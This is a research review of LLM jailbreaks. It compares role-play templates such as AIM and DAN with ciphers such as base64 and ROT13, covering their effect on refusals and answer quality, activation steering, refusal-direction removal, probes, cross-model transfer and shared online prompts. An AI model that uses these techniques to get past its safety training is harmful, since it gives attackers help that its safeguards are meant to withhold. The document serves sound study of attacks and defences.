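The hand-crafted prompts from 2023 did much worse a year later, which is harder to explain. Souly and colleagues list Wei and colleagues among researchers who count any reply without a refusal as a success. But Wei and colleagues' 2023 test put replies that misread the prompt in a separate category, so string matching can't have inflated its numbers. The test did give full credit to vague answers, which would score lower on StrongREJECT. The February version of the StrongREJECT study suggests instead that companies had trained newer models against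 published jailbreaks, and AIM's drop to zero on GPT-3.5 Turbo supports this. Measuring the two effects separately would require grading the original 2023 replies with StrongREJECT.

The results also depend on the prompt's wording, because "role play" means different things in these tests. AIM is a famous fixed template that a company can specifically train against. For SORRY-Bench, GPT-4 paraphrased 440 requests separately as role play, and the fiction template in the 2026 test is a third design. AIM's failure on a newer version of GPT-3.5 Turbo is therefore weak evidence about how well the other two work.

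Inspect Evals' *StrongREJECT*, a public implementation of the benchmark, has only one built-in jailbreak, AIM, though users can supply their own. A low score on AIM could mean only that the model's developers have dealt with one well-known prompt from 2023.

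## What each kind does to the quality of the answer

A jailbroken model may give a useless answer because it is still unwilling to help, or because the jailbreak has made it less able to. A refusal and a garbled reply both score zero on StrongREJECT, so the score can't be used to distinguish these causes. The difference matters for predicting what a determined attacker could get. A more persuasive prompt might overcome unwillingness, but if the model can't read a cipher, the attacker needs an easier cipher or a stronger model.

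Researchers test whether a jailbreak reduces a model's ability by using setups where the model has no reason to refuse. One setup applies the jailbreak to harmful requests and sends them to a model without safety training, which would have answered the plain requests too. The other applies it to harmless questions and sends them to a safety-trained model. If the answers in either setup are worse than the answers to the plain prompts, the jailbreak has probably reduced the model's ability.

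### The StrongREJECT experiments

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* reports experiments of both designs. Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to 313 harmful requests and sent the resulting prompts to Dolphin, the model trained to answer such requests. They also applied jailbreaks to 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and sent those to GPT-4o.

Souly and colleagues then compared each jailbreak's effect on answers with its effect on refusals, which they measured as the share of harmful requests that GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B did not refuse. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that prevented the most refusals tended to produce the worst answers, and they conclude that jailbreaks generally harm a model's capabilities.

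This trend may result partly from how it was measured. The experiments detected refusals by string matching, which counts nonsense as willingness. A cipher that no model can read would make the safety-trained models look very willing and, for the same reason, ruin Dolphin's answers. The experiments are good evidence that many jailbreaks lower quality, but weaker evidence that a jailbreak has to damage a model to get past its refusals.

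The February 2024 version of *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* gives more detail on individual styles. GPT-4 answered 78 percent of 168 MMLU questions correctly without a jailbreak. Its score fell below 50 percent when the questions were in Zulu or Hmong, and to 35 percent when they were in ROT13. These figures exclude replies that did not choose a valid option, so refusals don't explain the drop.

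Guessing among four options gives 25 percent, so 35 percent is a very low score. Suppose GPT-4 read a share k of the ROT13 questions perfectly and guessed the rest. Then

0.78k + 0.25(1 − k) = 0.35

which gives k = 0.19. Real misreadings are messier than this, but the score is what we would expect from a model that understood about a fifth of the questions.

Dolphin scored close to zero on harmful requests encoded in base64 or ROT13, or translated into Zulu, because it couldn't read them. It often "decoded" base64 as "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", whatever the text was. Templates leave the question readable but can still make the answer worse. Those that asked for a poem first, or for an answer in the form of a Wikipedia article, caused moderate losses.

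Encoding the reply gives the model another chance to make mistakes. In one example, GPT-4 received a physics question in a hybrid that used base64 for both the question and the answer. It worked out that the answer was A, but wrote Uw==, which is base64 for S, instead of QQ==.

### Refusals of harmless questions

The harmless-question design assumes that the model has no reason to refuse, but this assumption can fail badly. In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) put popular jailbreak templates around 11,000 harmless questions from 11 tasks, such as deciding whether a movie review is positive. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

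| Template | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 57.7 | 65.0 | 78.6 |
| Refusal suppression | 42.6 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 67.1 |
| Evil Confidant | 29.0 | 20.5 | 18.0 | 60.4 |
| AIM | 19.3 | 30.1 | 55.0 | 6.3 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's score under AIM is almost useless as a measure of its ability, because about 90 percent of its replies were invalid, mostly refusals. AIM had also stopped working for harmful requests on this version, from November 2023, so the model seems to have been refusing the template itself.

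Refusal suppression gives better evidence of a real loss of ability, because GPT-3.5 Turbo gave few invalid replies under it and its score still fell by 11.5 points. Results for Evil Confidant are harder to interpret because the template asks for "unhinged" answers, so a wrong answer may mean the model was playing its role well. Under both templates, larger Llama models gave more invalid replies, which makes their loss of ability look bigger than it is.

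### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, combined features of both designs. They took harmless questions with known answers, made a model refuse them, and then used jailbreaks to get it to answer. The jailbreak must overcome a real refusal, and anyone can check whether the answer is right, which is difficult with instructions for something dangerous.

They define the jailbreak tax as

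(U₀ − U₁) / U₀

where U₀ is the original model's accuracy and U₁ is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it actually answers. Leaving out unanswered questions keeps refusals from counting as a loss of ability.

Llama 3.1 70B originally answered 93.9 percent of grade-school math problems correctly. When it was jailbroken with PAIR, the method in which a language model keeps rewriting the request, only about 8 percent of its answers were correct, a relative drop of 91 percent. A simple instruction that canceled the order to refuse caused no drop, so teaching the model to refuse had not damaged its math.

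In another test, Nikolić and colleagues relied on Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing safety training. They reworded math problems to be about crimes or weapons while keeping the arithmetic the same, and Claude refused 93 percent of them. For comparison, they reworded the problems to be about unicorns and magic potions. PAIR and a similar method got answers to more than 99 percent of the crime and weapons versions, but jailbreaks lowered accuracy by up to 26 percent.

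Jailbreaks with similar success rates often reduced the accuracy of answers by very different amounts. This conflicts with the trend Souly and colleagues found, perhaps because Nikolić and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful only if the reply gave an answer in the required format. That test would usually reject nonsense that string matching counts as a success.

The study shows that jailbreaks can lower a model's accuracy and how to measure the loss, but it provides little evidence on whether templates or encodings lower it more, because none of its eight jailbreaks was a fixed role-play template or a cipher. The closest to an encoding was translation into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili, which reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on the hardest competition problems by more than 40 percent.

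### Twenty-eight jailbreaks on Claude models

Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic provide the most detailed comparison. They applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 with ciphers and 9 without, to harmless questions from five multiple-choice science benchmarks, mostly about biology. They tested five Claude models, then tested the strongest, Opus 4.6, again at its maximum thinking setting, which lets it reason at length before answering. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best score, as an attacker would.

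If A₀ is a model's accuracy on plain questions and A₁ its accuracy under a jailbreak, then

absolute loss = A₀ − A₁

relative loss = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀

Suppose a weak model's accuracy falls from 50 to 40 percent and a strong model's falls from 90 to 80 percent. Both have an absolute loss of 10 points, but the relative loss is 20 percent for the weak model and 11 percent for the strong one. Relative loss uses the same formula as the jailbreak tax, except that A₁ covers every question, so a refusal counts as a wrong answer.

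The table gives the losses calculated from the accuracy figures that Zhu and colleagues published. It lists CloningScenarios, a benchmark of questions about multi-step laboratory work, separately because its results differ from the others.

| Model | Average absolute loss | Average relative loss | Relative loss on CloningScenarios | Average relative loss on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 20.4 points | 33.1% | 31.1% | 33.6% |
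| Sonnet 4 | 16.0 points | 24.3% | 29.7% | 23.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 12.8 points | 18.6% | 27.4% | 16.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 9.2 points | 11.8% | 17.3% | 10.4% |
| Opus 4.6 | 8.9 points | 11.4% | 17.3% | 9.9% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 7.1 points | 7.7% | 24.5% | 3.5% |

Average losses fell steadily as models improved. At maximum thinking, Opus 4.6 lost little on four of the benchmarks, and CloningScenarios accounts for most of its average loss. Extra thinking raised its plain score on that benchmark from 75.8 to 97.0 percent but its jailbroken score only from 62.7 to 73.2 percent, so the relative loss grew. The benchmark also seems to be small, since all the plain scores are multiples of one thirty-third, which suggests 33 questions worth about 3 percentage points each.

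The multiple-choice format probably makes the losses look smaller than they would be on open-ended requests. On WMDP, a set of biosecurity questions with four options, a model that couldn't read any of the questions would still get about a quarter right by guessing. Haiku 4.5 scored 82.2 percent without a jailbreak, so guessing every answer would mean a relative loss of about 70 percent, not 100. In five of the ten ways of asking, the model also saw the answer choices in plain text, which could help it guess what an unreadable question was about. However, counting refusals as wrong answers may make some losses look larger.

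### Ciphers against other jailbreaks

The loss in answer quality from jailbreaks without ciphers dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4, then mostly stayed below 10 percent. The loss from ciphers fell more gradually. Leetspeak, base64 and Morse code barely reduced quality in the stronger models, but a few elaborate ciphers still noticeably reduced it in every model.

These groups don't match templates and functions exactly. In Zhu and colleagues' catalog, 9 of the 19 cipher jailbreaks are hybrids that also use a persona or injected instructions. The group without ciphers includes two kinds of machine-found strings and one jailbreak that encodes part of the exchange, but no simple character template like AIM. The difference between the groups is still informative, because we would expect it if a model has to learn each difficult code but needs only moderate ability to cope with distracting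 text around a readable question.

Nikolić and colleagues, however, found that the tax stayed about equally high for most attacks across Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The two studies used different model families and different jailbreaks. When another model rewrites a question, it may change the problem or bury it in a story, and a stronger target can't recover information that the rewriting has removed. A cipher that preserves the question exactly becomes less of an obstacle as the target gets better at decoding. Both findings could therefore be correct for the jailbreaks tested, though Nikolić and colleagues did tell some of their rewriting models not to change the question itself.

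### Where the accuracy goes

Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts from Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 on GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. Success at decoding correlated with accuracy at r = 0.793, so in a simple linear model, differences in decoding would account for about 63 percent of the variation in accuracy. Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Some of the correlation may reflect general ability, because Opus 4.5 also scores almost 19 points higher than Haiku 4.5 on the plain questions.

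Models also lost more accuracy when a jailbreak added more tokens to the prompt (rank correlation 0.69). The correlation held among the cipher jailbreaks (0.59) and among the other nine (0.72), so it does not arise just because ciphers make long prompts. The loss was not significantly related to how unusual the text was for a model.

This may explain why ciphers worsen answers to long questions. A template adds the same amount of text to any request, but a cipher lengthens the request itself. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that text takes up about 2.5 times as many tokens in a Caesar cipher. In the Claude tests, the median jailbreak added about 2,200 tokens to a GPQA question and almost 16,000 to a CloningScenarios question. Within CloningScenarios, the link between length and loss was weaker, at 0.41, perhaps because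 most of the prompts were already long.

Jailbreaks also seem to impair working through a problem more than recalling a fact. Averaged over all the models, the relative loss was 21.8 percent on GPQA, where reasoning step by step raises plain accuracy by about 25 points, and 12.0 percent on WMDP, where it raises accuracy by only 1 point. Zhu and colleagues suggest that decoding takes up capacity the model needs for reasoning and that small errors then build up, but they did not test this. They also cite Guo, Sleight and Roger, who found that models reason poorly when they have to write their reasoning in a cipher, even one they can translate accurately.

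Longer tasks could therefore be affected more. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 that doesn't refuse. The model worked as an agent, searching the web and handing parts of each task to other agents. It scored 58.6 percent without a jailbreak. Across nine jailbreaks, its score fell by an average of 40 percent in relative terms, far more than it did on single questions.

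| Jailbreak in the agent test | Uses a cipher? | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| ROT13 | Yes | 1.7% |
| Morse code | Yes | 60.7% |
| A long series of examples before the request | No | 75.6% |

The largest loss in the table came from a jailbreak without a cipher, so ciphers are not always the more damaging kind. ROT13, which GPT-4 mostly garbled in 2023, caused almost no loss. But the agents often switched back to ordinary English, using the cipher in only 27.5 to 76.5 percent of their turns, depending on the cipher. The test therefore doesn't show how well they would do if they had to use the cipher throughout.

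### Are better decoders easier to jailbreak?

A model that loses little accuracy when using a cipher can give an attacker a better answer, if it answers. Some researchers also argue that models become easier to jailbreak with ciphers as they get better at decoding. The difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on base64 in 2023 fits this claim, but later results are mixed.

Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* that layered ciphers succeeded on up to 72 percent of harmful requests with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight reasoning model, but on at most 8 percent with GPT-5, although both models could decode most of them. Rivasseau (2026) found in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* that older and smaller models produced gibberish when asked to use invented ciphers. Newer models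 could use the ciphers, though one still refused most harmful requests.

An encoded request succeeds with probability d × (1 − s), where d is the chance that the model decodes the request and s is the chance that it refuses after decoding. Better decoding raises d but doesn't determine s, because decoding and refusing are separate abilities, and a developer can improve both at once. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b differ much more in how often they comply than in how often they decode. The same was true of GPT-4 and Claude 2 with ASCII codes in the CipherChat study.

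The size of the gap between GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b is uncertain. Each figure is the highest of 12 variations on a set of 50 requests, so GPT-5's 8 percent is four answers. The grader also often marked gpt-oss-20b's replies as unsafe because of harmful material in the model's reasoning, which probably raised that model's score. Rivasseau's results rest on five attempts per model, too few to estimate a rate with any precision.

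Comparing models from different companies or years also mixes differences in decoding ability with every other difference between them. Size doesn't reliably indicate decoding ability either. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, the reasoning model o4-mini did much better than the larger GPT-4o, especially at Atbash, a rarer cipher than Caesar. Most models scored close to zero on more complex ciphers, even with worked examples.

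A fairer test would keep the model and its safety training fixed and vary only the cipher. Researchers could compare ciphers the model reads well with ones it reads badly, and include harmless requests to detect refusals based on format. If refusal carries over to everything the model can read, the model should refuse more harmful requests in the ciphers it reads better, without answering more of them. If it doesn't, the ciphers the model reads best should get harmful answers most often.

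## What model activations and transfer between models show

Role play and word splitting can both get past safety training, but a model's replies don't show whether they do so in the same way. To find out, researchers have examined the internal computations of open-weight models and tested whether jailbreaks that work on one model also work on others.

### Activations, probes and steering

A chat model processes text in layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer adjusts. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. The activations for the last token of a prompt are especially useful because they can reflect the whole prompt and the model starts its reply from there.

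We can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some directions in that space correspond to properties of the text. For instance, harmful requests might lie much farther along one direction than harmless requests.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations, such as whether the model will refuse. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

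Steering tests whether a direction affects behavior. While the model is running, researchers replace an activation h with

h + αv

where v is a chosen vector and α sets the strength. A negative α subtracts the vector. If the model then refuses requests it would have answered, v has some causal influence on refusal, though a large enough change can also disrupt the model in general.

### The refusal direction

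Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction. Let r be a vector of length 1 in that direction. Removing the direction means replacing each activation h with

h − (h · r) r

where h · r measures how far h extends along r. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, describe this removal as enough to jailbreak a model fully.

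Weakening the refusal direction can stop a model from refusing, but jailbreaks may also work in other ways. In a talk on jailbreaks, Angell (2026) noted that some machine-found suffixes seem to weaken this direction, but was unsure whether this explained the more successful prompts in ordinary language.

### Jailbreak vectors

Ball and colleagues looked for something that different jailbreaks have in common inside the model. They applied 25 kinds, most of them from the 2023 test by Wei and colleagues, to 352 harmful requests. The four open-weight models had 7 to 14 billion parameters: two sizes of Vicuna, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. For each kind of jailbreak that worked often enough, the researchers computed a jailbreak vector

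v = average of (a₁ − a₀)

where a₁ is the activation at the last token of a request with the jailbreak and a₀ is the activation for the same request without it, both from a middle layer.

For each jailbreak, they then took 20 requests on which it had succeeded and which had not been used to compute its vector. They subtracted the vectors, one at a time, from the activations at every token. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length. In a second test, they added each vector to the activations for 70 harmful requests with no jailbreak in the prompt. The table shows results for the larger Vicuna model.

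| Jailbreak | Success as a prompt | Jailbreaks still working after subtracting its vector | Plain requests answered after adding its vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM role play | 96.6% | 3.9% | 50.0% |
| Evil Confidant role play | 84.4% | 0.0% | 71.4% |
| Refusal suppression | 83.5% | 0.4% | 82.9% |
| Forced opening | 66.5% | 2.7% | 34.3% |
| Word splitting | 66.8% | 0.0% | 77.1% |
| Vowel removal | 17.6% | No vector | No vector |
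| Random vector | Not applicable | 66.2% | 2.9% |

Without steering, every figure in the third column would be 100 percent. Each of the five jailbreak vectors stopped more than 95 percent of the successful jailbreaks, including other kinds of jailbreak. Subtracting the refusal suppression vector made AIM fail on all 20 of its requests, and subtracting the AIM vector made refusal suppression fail on 18 of 20. The random vector stopped about a third of the jailbreaks, sometimes by garbling the output, whereas most jailbreak vectors produced direct refusals.

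Word splitting gives the most direct comparison of templates and functions. The word-splitting vector stopped every jailbreak in the test on both Vicuna models. With either the AIM or the refusal suppression vector, only one of 20 word-splitting prompts still worked on the larger Vicuna.

There is little evidence on other functions. Ball and colleagues left out base64 and ROT13, and vowel removal succeeded on only 4 to 18 percent of requests, too few to produce a useful vector. The mechanism that word splitting shares with templates may not extend to encodings in general, especially since word splitting leaves most of the text readable.

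### How much the vectors have in common

The vectors for different jailbreaks also point in similar directions. Most pairs had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Unrelated jailbreaks could also produce scores in this range, although it seems high for prompts as different as a story about Machiavelli and a list of banned words.

Each vector measures a change from the same starting point, the plain request. Suppose the plain request b and two jailbroken versions x₁ and x₂ are independent random points at the same distance from the center of the space. With thousands of dimensions, such points are almost perpendicular to one another, so

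(x₁ − b) · (x₂ − b) ≈ |b|²

and each difference has a length of about √2 × |b|. The cosine similarity is therefore about |b|² / 2|b|², or 0.5. Two jailbreaks with nothing in common except the plain request they started from would score about what Ball and colleagues found.

The steering results are stronger evidence, but the shared starting point affects them too. Subtracting any of these vectors moves the activations back toward those of a plain request, which the model refuses. We can get a rough idea of the size of this effect from a vector made from Italian translations, which rarely got harmful answers (3.7 percent of the time on the larger Vicuna and 0.9 percent on Qwen). Yet when we average the published results, subtracting the Italian vector left only 36 percent of the other jailbreaks working on the larger Vicuna, 15 percent on the smaller one and 4 percent on Qwen. Subtracting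 the random vector left between 57 and 66 percent working.

On the larger Vicuna, every vector from an effective jailbreak left 13 percent or less working, compared with 36 percent for the Italian vector. Effective jailbreaks therefore seem to share something besides their difference from a plain request. On Qwen, the gap is too small to support the same conclusion.

### Does the model still register harm?

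If templates work through competing objectives, a model's activations should still mark a request as harmful even as the model answers it. To measure this, Ball and colleagues had ChatGPT turn each harmful question into a harmless one with similar wording. They used the average difference in activations between the two sets as a harmfulness direction. They then measured how closely the activations at the end of a prompt matched this direction, with and without a successful jailbreak.

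The match was usually weaker with the jailbreak, even though most of the jailbreaks were templates. The fall was largest on the bigger Vicuna and much smaller on MPT. The size of the fall also didn't correspond closely to how often a jailbreak succeeded. The largest falls came from two templates that bury the request among unrelated writing tasks, and one succeeded on only 33 percent of requests on the bigger Vicuna. Evil Confidant caused a smaller fall on Qwen but succeeded 97 percent of the time.

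A weaker harmfulness signal under templates may not count against competing objectives as an explanation, because the signal may reflect the coming refusal as much as the perceived harm. It would then also be weak when other goals had outweighed refusal. Ball and colleagues took most of their measurements at the last token of the prompt, where Arditi and colleagues found activations linked to the decision to refuse. When Ball and colleagues added the harmfulness direction to harmless questions, the model refused them. Averaging over all the tokens of the prompt, which should depend less on the decision to refuse, gave smaller falls in the signal on every model except MPT.

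There is also evidence that a model can recognize harm and answer anyway. Ball and colleagues cite work by Zou and colleagues in which Vicuna still distinguished harmful from harmless instructions under two effective jailbreaks. Ball and colleagues measured only successful jailbreaks, so their results don't show whether the harmfulness signal falls less when a jailbreak fails.

### Probes that work only on familiar attacks

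Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) found in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* that a probe trained on some successful jailbreaks often fails to recognize others. Such transfer might be possible if successful jailbreaks shared a mechanism. They tested 300 harmful requests, each unaltered and in 35 jailbreak versions, for 10,800 prompts in all. They ran these on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and trained probes to predict success from the activations at the last prompt token, before the model had written anything.

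They tried a linear probe and two kinds of small neural network. The table gives the range of accuracy across the three, first on new prompts from attacks in the training data and then, on average, when one attack was left out of that data.

| Model | Attacks seen in training | Attacks left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 70–77% | 47–61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86–88% | 55–62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81–83% | 55–64% |
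| Ministral 8B | 87–89% | 74–79% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79–81% | 41–51% |

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks rely on different internal features. Of the five models, they describe only Ministral, where the probes transferred best, as lacking explicit safety training.

A probe can have low accuracy on a new attack even if it has found a shared signal, because accuracy also depends on the threshold for predicting success. The probes were trained on equal numbers of successes and failures, but the results for left-out attacks list all 300 requests per attack, which suggests that the researchers did not balance those sets. If a new attack succeeded on 10 percent of requests and a probe trained on balanced data predicted success for half of all requests, it would wrongly flag 40 percent of them and be only 60 percent accurate, even if it ranked every success above every failure.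 A measure based on ranking alone would avoid this problem.

The study also provides little evidence about whether templates and encodings share a mechanism. Kirch and colleagues left out only the ten most successful attacks on each model, and judging by their published rankings, at most one of those ten was an encoding (leetspeak on Gemma and vowel removal on Llama 3.1). Most of the failed transfers were therefore between templates.

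Base64 was among the seven least successful attacks on every model. At least two of the five models probably could not read it, since *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* found that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B could not. Such a model's activations can show how it reacts to text it cannot read, but not how a model that understands a harmful request in base64 comes to answer it.

The success of role play varied much more between models. AIM succeeded on more than 90 percent of requests to Ministral but ranked in the lower half of attacks on Gemma and Llama 3.2. Evil Confidant was among the three most successful attacks on Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Ministral. A role-play template's success on one small model is therefore a poor guide to its success on others.

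Kirch and colleagues also used their probes to steer the models. Without steering, the models answered 21.0 percent of 100 plain harmful requests on average. Pushing the activations toward what one of the neural-network probes associated with success raised this to 41.0 percent, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 4.8 percent. With the linear probe, the figures were 27.8 and 15.2 percent. The researchers had trained the probes mostly on jailbreak prompts, but steering with them also changed the responses to plain requests, which suggests some overlap in what different attacks affect. They acknowledge that their probes may have missed shared features.

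### How both results can hold

A vector from one jailbreak can undo another even if a probe trained on the first can't detect the second. For example, suppose a model has only two activations, with these invented values.

| Prompt | Activations | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | (4, 0) | Refusal |
| Role play | (1, 2) | Answer |
| Refusal suppression | (1, −2) | Answer |

Assume that the model refuses whenever the first number is above 2.5. The second number reflects the style of the prompt and has no effect on refusal. The jailbreak vectors are then (−3, 2) for role play and (−3, −2) for refusal suppression, with a cosine similarity of 0.38. Subtracting the refusal suppression vector from the role-play activations gives

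(1, 2) − (−3, −2) = (4, 4)

The first number is above 2.5 again, so the model refuses. The second number is now further from its value for a plain request, but that doesn't matter.

We can train a linear probe to distinguish the successful role play from the refused plain request. If x and y are the two activations, a natural probe computes −3x + 2y and predicts an answer when the result is above −5.5, halfway between the two prompts' scores. Role play scores 1, so the probe correctly predicts an answer. Refusal suppression scores −7, so the probe wrongly predicts a refusal. The probe's score depends partly on style, which happened to separate success from failure in the training data.

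Ball and colleagues found that model activations reflect a jailbreak's style, with prompts that use the same jailbreak clustering together. On the Vicuna models, activations for refusal suppression were close to those for a rule requiring short words, while activations for AIM were close to those for a forced opening that makes the model begin like a gleeful villain. *The Assistant Axis* reports that persona prompts shift models away from their default character, and this shift may be part of what distinguishes role play from other styles.

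Ball and colleagues compared jailbroken requests with plain ones, while Kirch and colleagues compared successful jailbreak attempts with failed ones. A feature that all jailbreak attempts share, successful or not, would show up only in the first comparison.

Kirch and colleagues also limited their steering to changes that left MMLU scores nearly the same. Ball and colleagues noticed that their steering sometimes made replies repetitive, so they may have achieved larger effects partly by changing the activations more.

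### Jailbreaks that work on more than one model

A jailbreak transfers if a prompt that works on one model also works on another. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, which Angell presented, measured transfer among 20 open-weight models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. The researchers applied 33 jailbreaks to the 313 StrongREJECT requests and sampled ten replies to each prompt from each model, about two million in total. Another language model judged the replies.

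The researchers wanted to know whether jailbreaks transfer more often between models that represent ordinary text in similar ways. Two models' raw activations aren't comparable, because the lists of numbers can differ in length and the same number can mean different things in each model. So the researchers ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each model and recorded, for each prompt, which 100 others had the closest activations. Two models count as similar if they tend to give a prompt the same neighbors. For example, if both place "How do I boil an egg?" near "How do I poach an egg?", that raises their similarity.

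Similar models tended to share vulnerabilities, though Angell called the overall correlation loose. The correlation was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, and no pair of highly similar models had low transfer. A jailbreak's strength on one model also helped predict whether it would work on another.

Persona-style jailbreaks transferred far more often than ciphers. According to the study's abstract, this fits the idea that natural-language attacks exploit representations that models share, while ciphers rely on quirks of individual models.

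"Persona-style" is misleading here because Angell used the term in the talk for requests that another model has rewritten to sound educational or to appeal to authority, and gave PAIR as an example. These are not fixed role-play templates like AIM, which worked very well on only three to six of the 20 models. The finding is therefore better evidence that persuasive rewording transfers than that role play does.

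Some of the gap in transfer between the two groups could also come from their different success rates. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds on half of all requests on each of two models, and its successes on one are unrelated to its successes on the other. Half of the requests that succeed on the first model would still succeed on the second by chance. For a cipher that succeeds on 5 percent of requests on each model, only 5 percent would. A comparison has to subtract this chance transfer to show that persuasive prompts exploit something the models share.

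A cipher also can't transfer to a model that can't decode it, and some of these models had only 500 million parameters. In one of Angell's examples, a model seemed to misunderstand a request written without vowels, and it gave general advice about remote access instead of the harmful program requested. Poor transfer among small models therefore doesn't show that a cipher would fail to transfer between two models that both read it well.

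### Shared representations or shared gaps in safety training

The study's abstract goes further and describes transfer as a consequence of similar representations "rather than a fragile byproduct of safety training". The correlation alone can't establish this, because models from the same family had more similar representations but probably also more similar safety training. Someone in Angell's audience pointed out that a model would represent harmless prompts almost identically just before and just after refusal training, yet respond very differently to harmful ones.

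The researchers therefore tried to change similarity directly. They fine-tuned one model on another's replies to thousands of harmless prompts and a smaller number of refusals to harmful requests. Similarity rose in all three pairs they tried. Jailbreaks that worked on the fine-tuned model then transferred to the other model more often, and the increase was greater for larger models. The effect was modest for a fixed set of jailbreaks and stronger for suffixes that a program had optimized against the fine-tuned model.

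The fine-tuning experiment is better evidence than the correlation, but training one model on another's replies changes more than its representations. It also learns the other model's phrasing and perhaps when to hesitate, so more than one change could explain the rise in transfer. Angell called the experiment a causal intervention, while the abstract says only that fine-tuning "systematically increases transfer".

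The same experiments show how hard it is to separate representations from safety training. AIM worked on Qwen 2.5 7B almost 90 percent of the time but was much weaker against Llama 3.1 8B. After fine-tuning on Llama's replies to harmless prompts, plus the refusals, Qwen began to refuse AIM too, although the data contained no jailbreaks. Without the refusals, fine-tuning broke Qwen's safety training. Making the models more similar may have transferred Llama's resistance to AIM, but only when the training data included some refusals.

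Shared representations and gaps in safety training are also compatible explanations. Suppose two models both represent a persuasive request as closer to a student's question than to a criminal's. If safety training taught both models to refuse only requests closer to the criminal's, both will answer. The prompt succeeds because safety training didn't cover requests represented this way, and it transfers because the two models represent it similarly.

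*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that attacks that directly altered a language model's internal representations could jailbreak that model but did not transfer to others. This is consistent with the link between similarity and transfer, because two models can represent the same prompts as similar while using different numbers to represent them. Each model processes a written prompt through its own layers, so the prompt can have the same effect in both, whereas a change to one model's activations may have no meaningful effect when applied to another's.

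## What people use against deployed systems

Researchers choose the jailbreaks in a benchmark, so benchmarks can't show which ones people use in practice. Better evidence comes from prompts users have posted online, exercises and contests in which people attack a model, and companies' reports of misuse. Public prompts are mostly role play, while collections from experts who attack filtered models contain many ciphers. Much of this difference comes from how people assembled each collection.

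### Prompts that people share

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, collected 78 prompts from jailbreakchat.com, the site that hosted AIM and Evil Confidant. They sorted the prompts into ten patterns and the patterns into three types. A prompt can belong to more than one type.

| Type | What the prompt does | Prompts, out of 78 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretending | Changes the setting, for instance to a game, but still asks for the answer | 76 |
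| Privilege escalation | Tells the model that its restrictions no longer apply, for instance because it is in "developer mode" | 14 |
| Attention shifting | Changes the task as well, for instance from answering a question to continuing a story | 5 |

The published totals of test attempts imply that character role play, one of the pretending patterns, appeared in 70 of the 78 prompts. None of the ten patterns is a cipher, and the closest, translation, appeared in one prompt.

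Liu and colleagues say pretending is so common because it works well and takes no special knowledge. Anyone can invent a character, whereas writing a translation attack requires knowing two languages. Their definition of a jailbreak prompt as a general template is probably another reason, since it mostly excludes functions that transform the input, such as encodings.

They also measured how often each pattern worked on ChatGPT. Two of their eight topics, political campaigning and government decisions, need to be left out because ChatGPT answered those questions without a jailbreak. On the other six, role play succeeded 83 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for prompts that present the request as a program to run. ChatGPT sometimes explained the program instead of answering the question inside it. Only two prompts used the program pattern, so the comparison is weak evidence about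 such prompts in general.

Old prompts become less effective, and users replace them. Version 5.0 of DAN succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts, compared with 196 for version 7.0 and all 200 for version 9.0. Liu and colleagues attribute version 5.0's lower success rate to OpenAI's efforts to block it. Prompt-sharing sites therefore tend to fill up with the prompts that worked most recently.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, assembled a much larger collection of 15,140 prompts, posted between December 2022 and December 2023, from Reddit, the chat platform Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, relying mainly on users' own labels.

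They then linked prompts with similar wording into 131 groups, only 11 of which had nine or more prompts. The earliest and most widespread of these consists of DAN and its close variants. Others invoke a developer mode, set up two characters who give opposite answers, place the model in a fictional world or ask for the answer as a narrative. The researchers do not describe any of these groups as built on a cipher.

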